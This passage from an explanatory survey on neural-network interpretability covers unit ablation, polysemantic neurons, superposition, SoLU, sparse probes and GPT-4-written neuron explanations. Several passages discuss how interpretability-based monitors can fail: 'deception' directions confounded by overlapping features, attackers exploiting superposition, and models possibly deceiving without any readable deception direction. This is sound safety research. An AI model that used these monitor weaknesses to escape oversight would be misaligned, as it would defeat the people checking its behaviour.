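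The method produces a vector even if the "concept" is a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat it, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and accept a concept only if the average share is significantly different from one half. In two widely used classifiers, this confirmed that stripes matter for zebras, red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. But the vector also reflects whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits.

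A concept activation vector is a direction fitted to a concept that a researcher chose. If the network's output is sensitive to that direction, the direction has some effect on the computation, but nearby directions may have much the same effect. The sensitivity score S also measures only the effect of a tiny change along the direction, which can differ from the effect of removing the concept altogether.

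### Removing units from a classifier

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond selectively to one class of pictures matter more to a network than other units. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μₒₜₕₑᵣ) / (μₘₐₓ + μₒₜₕₑᵣ)

where μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μₒₜₕₑᵣ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for ships and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for ships scores 1.

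They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Removing selective units from a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did no more damage than removing others.

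Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers who are trying to understand networks. They noted that they had measured selectivity for the classes the network was trained to name. A unit that detects wheels would respond to several kinds of vehicle and might score low, so their results may not apply to such units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong measure. In an AlexNet that classified 365 kinds of places, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. A loss of 15 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the overall average by 15/365, or about 0.04 points, so a unit can be important for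 one class and have almost no effect on overall accuracy.

More than half of the conv5 units, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing selective units tended to cause larger drops in the worst-affected class, although these units still mattered less for overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any removal, because some class will always do worse by chance. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, by rotating the layer, setting one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotating it back. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit. The units therefore differed from random directions in their effect on the network's answers, as well as in the images they responded to.

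Bau and colleagues in 2020 removed groups of units from VGG-16, a larger classifier of places with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. They also removed the 20 most important units, and, in a separate test, all the others:

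| Units removed | Ski resorts against other places (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Across all classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points. In this layer, the network relied on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts, rather than a single dedicated unit. Many units in the group were individually meaningful and helped recognise several classes. Units that were important for more classes tended to match Broden-style concepts more closely.

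Bau and colleagues also fooled the network into classifying a ski resort as a bedroom by making changes to the picture that were too small for a person to notice. Among the same units, those for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. A monitor based on these units would therefore have been wrong too.

### Removing units from an image generator

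A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Its units are active before the picture exists, so they can't be responding to objects in it. But we can still compare where a unit is active with where objects later appear, and then change the unit to see whether the objects change.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used this method to find units that matched objects such as tables and sofas. In one generator of living rooms, 65 of the 512 units in a layer matched sofas. They also found that an object usually depends on more than one unit, so they searched for groups with a large joint effect and removed 20 units at a time.

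The effect of removing units depended on the object. In a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. The researchers suspected that the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. In the 2020 work, removing the 20 units that best matched trees from a generator of churches reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also have been able to produce trees.

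When Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units at a point on a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that fitted the building. Activating the same units on a tree or in the sky had almost no effect. The later layers evidently combined the door signal with information about its surroundings, so the effect of setting a unit by hand can't be predicted from the unit alone.

The most practical result was that a person could find units linked to visual flaws in about ten minutes, by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most. The person picked out 20 units that were active where one generator's pictures had obvious flaws. Removing them reduced the distance between generated and real pictures, by a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. So looking at the pictures that activate a unit most, as Szegedy and colleagues had done,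 could find units with a large causal effect, as long as someone then tested them by removal.

Removing these units showed that they caused objects to appear, but not that they were active every time those objects appeared. In a network that generated pictures of kitchens, the activation of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window. The network generated many pictures with large windows without activating that unit.

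### Multimodal and polysemantic units

In early 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a general-purpose vision system. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reported that some of CLIP's units responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Unit 244 in the second-to-last layer of one version of CLIP responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* compares this unit to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. An older image classifier, Inception v1, had a unit that responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

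The Spider-Man unit is evidence that a single unit can carry a concept that has no common visual appearance. But the unit also responded to photographs of real spiders and to spider-themed icons, so it would be a poor detector of Spider-Man in pictures that may contain spiders. Goh and colleagues found no exact counterpart of the Jennifer Aniston cell, but they found a unit for the television series *Friends* that responded to her, much as the human cell had responded to her co-star.

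A person can see the connection between Spider-Man and spiders, but researchers had already found units that responded to concepts with no connection they could see. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes generating pictures that strongly activate each unit, to find out what it responds to. The researchers grouped similar pictures that activated a unit, averaged the pictures in each group, and adjusted the pixels of each average to activate the unit more. For the output units, which stand for classes such as "restaurant" and "ostrich", this produced recognisable versions of the class. Units in the two layers before the output tended to respond to a variety of concepts. One produced a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and starting from a different average often made no difference for units like this. Other units in the same layers consistently produced a single recognisable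 thing, such as an arch or a bird that looked like a quail.

A blended picture is inconclusive, because a unit that detected dogs in bathtubs might produce the same one. It can also be unclear whether a unit responds to several concepts or to one that people have no word for. In 2017, Bau and colleagues included among their examples of detectors a unit in another classifier, GoogLeNet, that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. They described it as a generalisation, which makes sense because a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, whereas the dog and the bathtub have no such obvious link.

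Units like the dog-and-bathtub one became known as polysemantic, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives them as one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions to neurons. A combination of neurons may respond to one concept even if each neuron responds to several, as in the earlier example of dogs and cars. Researchers had sometimes found such combinations in image networks by fitting them to labelled concepts, as in Net2Vec. But they had no good explanation for why a network would mix unrelated concepts in one unit until superposition offered one.

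## Superposition, 2022: how a layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, units like the dog-and-bathtub one arise when a layer has more features than dimensions. Each feature can still have its own direction, but the directions have to overlap, so each neuron contributes to several of them. The idea is older than 2022. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2018, for a simple statistical model of text, that the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely and found superposition in them.

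### Two separate claims

The hypothesis combines two claims that people often merge. One is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has a direction. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the layer's activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

The values may depend on the input in complicated ways, but the activation vector is a plain sum once the values are given. In superposition, there are also more features (n) than dimensions (m), and the values can still be recovered from h with little error. The earlier example of dogs and cars had directions but no superposition, because it had two features and two dimensions. A successful probe or steering experiment is therefore evidence for directions but not for superposition.

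Elhage and colleagues had two main reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Word vectors seemed to work this way, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". A neuron in the next layer can also pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step, because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

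*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that the linear claim is well defined only for a particular model, dataset, location in the model and definition of a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the claim into linear representation, which is the sum above, and linear accessibility, which means that a dot product with some probe vector recovers each feature's value.

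A feature's probe vector can differ from the feature's own direction. Suppose a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation and a car adds (0.8, 0.6). Using the dog's direction as the probe gives a car a score of 0.8. The probe (1, −4/3) gives a dog 1 and a car 0. So (1, 0) is the right vector to add to steer the network towards dogs, but a poor one for detecting them. Garg and colleagues show that each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, and that the directions themselves may overlap heavily.

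### A network that only stores features

The main model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers and then tries to restore the list. The n numbers are the features. The researchers supply them, so they know exactly what the network should represent. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

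h = Wx, then output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ, so the output for feature i is the ReLU of the sum of three terms: |wᵢ|²xᵢ, the total of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j, and a constant bias bᵢ. The second term is interference, which disappears if the directions are perpendicular. Training minimises the squared difference between each feature and its output, weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ.

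The model applies no nonlinearity to h, so the coordinates of h are not neurons, and rotating them changes nothing. This part of the work shows whether a layer can hold more features than dimensions, but not what its neurons would look like.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Three features are each either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. Their directions have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The bias is zero.

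| Active features | WᵀWx | After the ReLU | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (1 − p)³ |
| One | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3p(1 − p)² |
| Two | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 | 3p²(1 − p) |
| Three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | p³ |

When one feature is active, the interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the network recovers all three values exactly. When two are active, each weakens the other by half. When all three are active, their directions cancel and h is the same as when none is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell these two cases apart.

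The expected error is 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Without superposition, the model gives two features their own axes and always outputs the average, p, for the third. The error is then the variance of the third feature, p − p². The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and packing is better for any smaller p. At p = 0.05, the error is about 0.004 with packing and about 0.048 without it, 12 times as much.

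The advantage depends entirely on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature would leave errors of −½ on each of the other two. Rescaling the directions and adjusting the bias reduces the error, but even the best linear readout of the packed features has an error of p − p², the same as dropping one of them. This agrees with the experiments, in which a network without the ReLU kept only the m most important features, whatever their sparsity.

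### How sparsity and importance change the result

Elhage and colleagues trained a version with the ReLU on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

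In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that if two neighbours are active at strength 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31. If only one is active, reading along the other still gives 0.31. The ReLU alone doesn't remove this interference because it is positive. Training produced a negative bias that cancels it, and slightly longer directions that compensate for the bias.

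The researchers then trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second relative to the first. The second feature was either missing, stored opposite the first, or given the dimension to itself. The best solution switched abruptly between these outcomes as the settings changed. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

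Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For the 120° arrangement this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, as one would expect for three features in two dimensions. The trained networks' features clustered at such fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons.

Which features shared a dimension depended on how often they occurred together. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, while features that never did got opposite ones. If real networks behave similarly, their units should mix concepts that rarely appear in the same input, and those concepts would often look unrelated to a person.

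To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer. In one experiment, the layer had five neurons for ten features of decreasing importance. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented only one feature. When they were active 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features still had their own neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. When they were active at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. A single layer can therefore contain both neurons that carry one concept and concepts spread over several neurons.

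Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between the outcomes were quite different with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy geometry was partly a product of their setup.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference is noise a network has to suppress when features are sparse and weakly correlated. When features are strongly correlated, their overlap can help to reconstruct them, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. Networks trained on such data arrange features in clusters and circles, which resemble structures that researchers have found in language models. Two features may therefore have similar directions because they are correlated, not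 because the layer ran out of space.

### Why there is room for so many directions

Two dimensions leave little room for extra directions, but the room grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, m. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is only 1/√m. The probability that it is further than ε from zero is at most 2e^(−mε²/2), which shrinks exponentially as m grows.

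Suppose we draw N random directions in m dimensions. They form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below N²e^(−mε²/2). If N is at most e^(mε²/4), that expected number is less than one, so some set of N directions must have no such pair. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees a set of about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

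However, small overlaps add up. If k other features are active and each overlaps a probe by up to ε, the reading can be wrong by up to kε. To keep the total error fixed, each overlap has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, so by the formula above, the width must grow in proportion to k² log N. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and linear probes works with much less width if the readings have to be accurate for every combination of up to k active features.

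Elhage and colleagues had estimated the limits of superposition with a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. There, the required width grows only in proportion to k, but the recovery method has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a linear probe can't do. In both cases, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the layer can't handle many active features at once. The ten on/off units with a distributed code had the same limitation.

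Because features overlap, a monitor's positive score on a "deception" direction could come from unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues warned that this makes it risky to judge an input by how closely its activations resemble those of known deceptive examples. An attacker could also exploit the overlaps by making many small changes whose interference adds up on one feature. In the toy model, the damage from such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

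### Storing features and computing with them

To store features, a layer only has to preserve their values. A working network also has to compute new features, such as whether two given features are both active, and this requires more width.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could be positive or negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features. When features were almost always active, each neuron in the trained network served a single feature. The rarer the features were, the more neurons served several, and when features were active 0.1% of the time, all neurons were highly polysemantic.

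*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how one layer can compute, for every pair of on/off features, whether both are active. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether features A and B are both active, we average the neurons connected to both. Other active features also turn on some of these neurons, but if few features are active at once, the average stays close to the right answer. The required width grows as the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of features. This is slow growth for enormous networks, but for a million features the eighth power of log₂ n is already about 25 billion, so the result does not give a practical estimate of the width needed.

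*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) established the first lower bounds on computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues explain that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m, but a fixed number of such layers can compute only about m²/log m new ones. Suppose the same architecture must be able to output any N chosen pairs in any order. Specifying one of the N! orders takes about N log N bits, and a layer with m × m weights of fixed precision holds only about m² bits, so m² must be at least roughly N log N. The limit doesn't apply to a network that always computes the same function, which is why the method with random subsets can use fewer neurons.

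These results also leave open whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that the network did better than it would by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to the network's design, which unintentionally mixed the features in the target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without mixing and found that it handled half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared neurons among features only when they penalised large errors more heavily than squared error does. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. Squared error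 is enough to produce superposition in the storage model, so results about storage do not necessarily apply to computation.

A wide enough layer can make every pair of concepts readable, even if its weights are random and untrained. A probe that detects "A and B" therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute this combination during training.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

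Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their toy model fits what researchers see in real networks. In Inception v1, for instance, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. But polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence for superposition, because a network can have them for other reasons.

The features may be rotated, as in the example of dogs and cars, where one neuron responded to both concepts although the layer had room for both. Features can also share a neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues, who trained networks with at least as many neurons as features. Some features happened to start out on the same neuron and stayed there through training.

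A network could also use a nonlinear code, in which features have no directions. Elhage and colleagues give an example in which one neuron could store two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, as the value t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place gives x rounded down to a tenth, and the remaining digits give y. Elhage and colleagues doubted that networks use such codes much, because the codes are hard to learn and a network has to unpack the numbers before it can do much with them.

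In a compositional code, neurons represent parts or combinations that the network uses to build what it needs. For example, a layer can multiply x by y using the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who expected an "x" neuron and a "y" neuron would think all of these neurons were polysemantic, although there are only two features. A network could also encode items as binary numbers, so that each neuron is active for half of the items and no item has its own direction.

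These explanations call for different remedies. If the features are only rotated, rotating them back makes every neuron monosemantic. Under superposition, no rotation can do this, so researchers need more directions than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn these directions. Demonstrating superposition requires showing that a layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

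The output layer provides a better argument for superposition in language models than the neurons do. A model has to score every token in its vocabulary, and there are usually many more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) treats tokens as features and predicts that interference between them makes a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the residual stream. In open-weight language models, the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. However, this analysis covers only the output layer and doesn't show that interference causes the trend.

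The usual argument for superposition in the layers in between is that language models know about more people, places and things than they have neurons. This argument assumes that a model needs a separate direction for everything it knows.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, challenged that assumption in 2024 in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all are. Superposition requires only the weak version, which Smith considers well supported. He considers the strong version speculative. He also separates both versions from the assumption that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation.

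The difference matters for a safety strategy that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to rule out certain harmful behaviours, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Smith argues that this works only if the list includes everything the model represents and each entry is understandable.

One of his objections is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A method that looks for more directions could return nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". The longer list looks more detailed but hides the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately. Other directions might have a clear role but no counterpart in the input or output, like a variable that counts how often a program has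 repeated a step.

Smith's more fundamental objection, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may follow the rule for moving knights through many small mechanisms, with no part that stands for the rule. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and the reasons for the choice may not be represented anywhere in the system. Smith suggests that the same could be true of goals and deceptiveness, in which case a model could behave deceptively without having a "deception" direction for a monitor to read.

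The objection is strongest against attempts to prove that something is absent. Smith accepts that many important things have directions, and that looking for them can uncover worrying behaviour. Elhage and colleagues did not think a list of features would be enough on its own. They expected any model that represents the world to have features for bad behaviour, so they suggested that researchers would have to show that these features play no part in particular computations.

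A commenter on Smith's essay replied that existing methods can't tell whether the strong hypothesis is false for a network or is true but people don't understand the features. Smith agreed that these possibilities are distinct and that the linear claim is hard to test alone. He added that, if a true set of features existed, sufficiently large sparse autoencoders should converge on it, and that he knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models. The same commenter had found that many concepts couldn't be steered well with a single direction, and took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. The evidence is weak because the method for finding the direction may have failed, or the feature may be curved and need more than one direction.

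Another commenter defended directions by arguing that a network deciding between two options needs a boundary between them, and that the direction perpendicular to this boundary represents the decision. Smith answered that the many directions researchers have already found to affect behaviour are stronger evidence than theoretical arguments like this one. A direction for a decision also doesn't have to contain the reasons for it, so one could find a direction for AlphaZero's chosen move and still not know why the program chose it.

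## Language-model neurons examined one by one, 2022 to 2024

Researchers who moved from image networks to language models found the neurons harder to interpret. Many neurons in a transformer's MLP layers seemed polysemantic, and those in the first layer were especially puzzling. One possible remedy was to train models whose neurons were easier to interpret.

### An architecture that favours single neurons

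Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic shortly before their toy-model experiments. They replaced the usual nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately, with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The operation therefore largely preserves a feature that has its own neuron but shrinks one spread over many neurons almost to zero.

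This change alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. With both changes, models with 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

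The researchers then judged 660 neurons. At each of five model sizes, they drew 60 from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. The last 60 came from a model that had the extra LayerNorm but not the softmax. For each neuron, a judge who didn't know which model it came from saw about 20 excerpts that strongly activated it. The judge had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the judges found a rule for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. Some neurons were specific, such as one that responded to numbers only when they counted people.

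The LayerNorm complicates this result. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is about a sixth as long as SoLU's output for (4, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm then restores the first vector to (1, −1, 1, −1) and rescales both to the same length. The judges saw activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them afterward, so a feature that looked negligible to the judges could still have a large effect.

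Some evidence suggests that models used this route. One researcher sorted about a thousand excerpts for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text, although he sorted the excerpts informally and knew which were which. The change in performance also fits superposition, since models got worse when they couldn't spread features over neurons and recovered when they could. But Elhage and colleagues originally added the LayerNorm to make training easier, which may also explain part of the recovery.

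They later added a warning that their scoring method, which used the excerpts that activate a neuron most, shows only whether the neuron has a single meaning when it is strongly active. After further experiments, they no longer thought this was a good guide to whether it has a single meaning in general.

### Looking for the neurons that match a concept

Another approach is to start with a concept and search for its neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, did this with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use at most k neurons in a layer, rather than all of them. With k = 1, the probe is a single neuron with a threshold. Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs alone. For small k, the researchers used an algorithm that can prove its choice is the best from a shortlist of promising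 neurons. For larger k, they started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven open Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real instances that the probe detects).

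If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with a larger k, the feature may have its own neuron. If the probe needs several neurons, superposition is one explanation, but there are others. A model could represent "athlete" with separate neurons for different sports. It could also represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A single-neuron probe would do badly in both cases, even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

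The clearest case of superposition was in the early layers. The researchers looked for neurons that responded to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to other phrases containing just one of the two words. They found many that seemed to do this nearly perfectly, but on a much larger body of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". No single neuron could identify "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other phrase in the text.

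This resembles the 1986 model of word reading, in which shared units had to indicate the same feature. Compound words suit such a code because only one can end at a given token, so no two are active at once.

In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed dedicated to a particular context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word. When the researchers set a French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the model's loss rose by an average of 8% on French text and hardly changed on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron in a large model can therefore be a good detector even if the model barely depends on it.

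Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to prove that these neurons have a single meaning. The French neuron also responded to French names in other text, and many of the code neurons did not respond to comments in code. As with cells in the brain, no sample of inputs can rule out a rare second meaning.

Even a high score can be misleading. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of research papers, but fewer than half of all its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random pieces of text that they barely affected the score. A monitor for titles based on this neuron would still raise a false alarm at every section heading.

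### Explanations written by GPT-4

Neither method could cover a whole model, because people had to inspect the neurons or supply the concepts. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4, a much larger model than the one they studied, GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives excerpts of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003".
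2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives only the description and new excerpts, and predicts the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron's behaviour scores about 0.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, with an average score of 0.151. More than 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting. A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

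*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a high score can also be misleading. Scoring used the five excerpts that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong for one of the two years it names, but the score reflects this only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the probability of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

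They therefore tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the best-explained 0.6% of the model's neurons. For each explanation, they collected sentences with phrases that fitted it and sentences with phrases that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday" and active on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. A monitor based on such descriptions would miss about a third of the cases it was meant to catch, and many of its alarms would be false.

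Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their explanations implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, setting it to the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour in this way. When they changed larger groups of neurons, on most tasks those with the best explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones.

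This was partly because of the explanations. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test sentences, the effect was much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The concept was therefore concentrated in a minority of neurons, though still hundreds of them.

### A description for every neuron in a Llama model

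In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used the same method to describe all 458,752 neurons in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and produced better explanations. Because this model has gated MLP layers, its neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so the researchers wrote two descriptions for each neuron, one for each sign. One neuron was strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive on text about the East Coast.

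For each sign of a neuron's activation, a small fine-tuned language model proposed 25 descriptions. A second fine-tuned model predicted activations from each description, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the actual activations. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, these descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise the descriptions to improve their scores, which averaged 0.55. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

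These scores are not comparable with the earlier average of 0.151. The model and the texts were different, and scoring now used 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most and only five random ones. The fine-tuned predictor also raised the scores. With an ordinary language model as the predictor, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones.

Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their descriptions cover mainly strong activations, although the behaviour someone wants to explain sometimes depends on weaker ones. They also found that some neurons whose descriptions mentioned the Bible were active on unrelated text. Researchers can use their database to search a whole model for neurons related to a topic, but each description is only a first guess about what a neuron detects.

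### Neurons that recur across training runs

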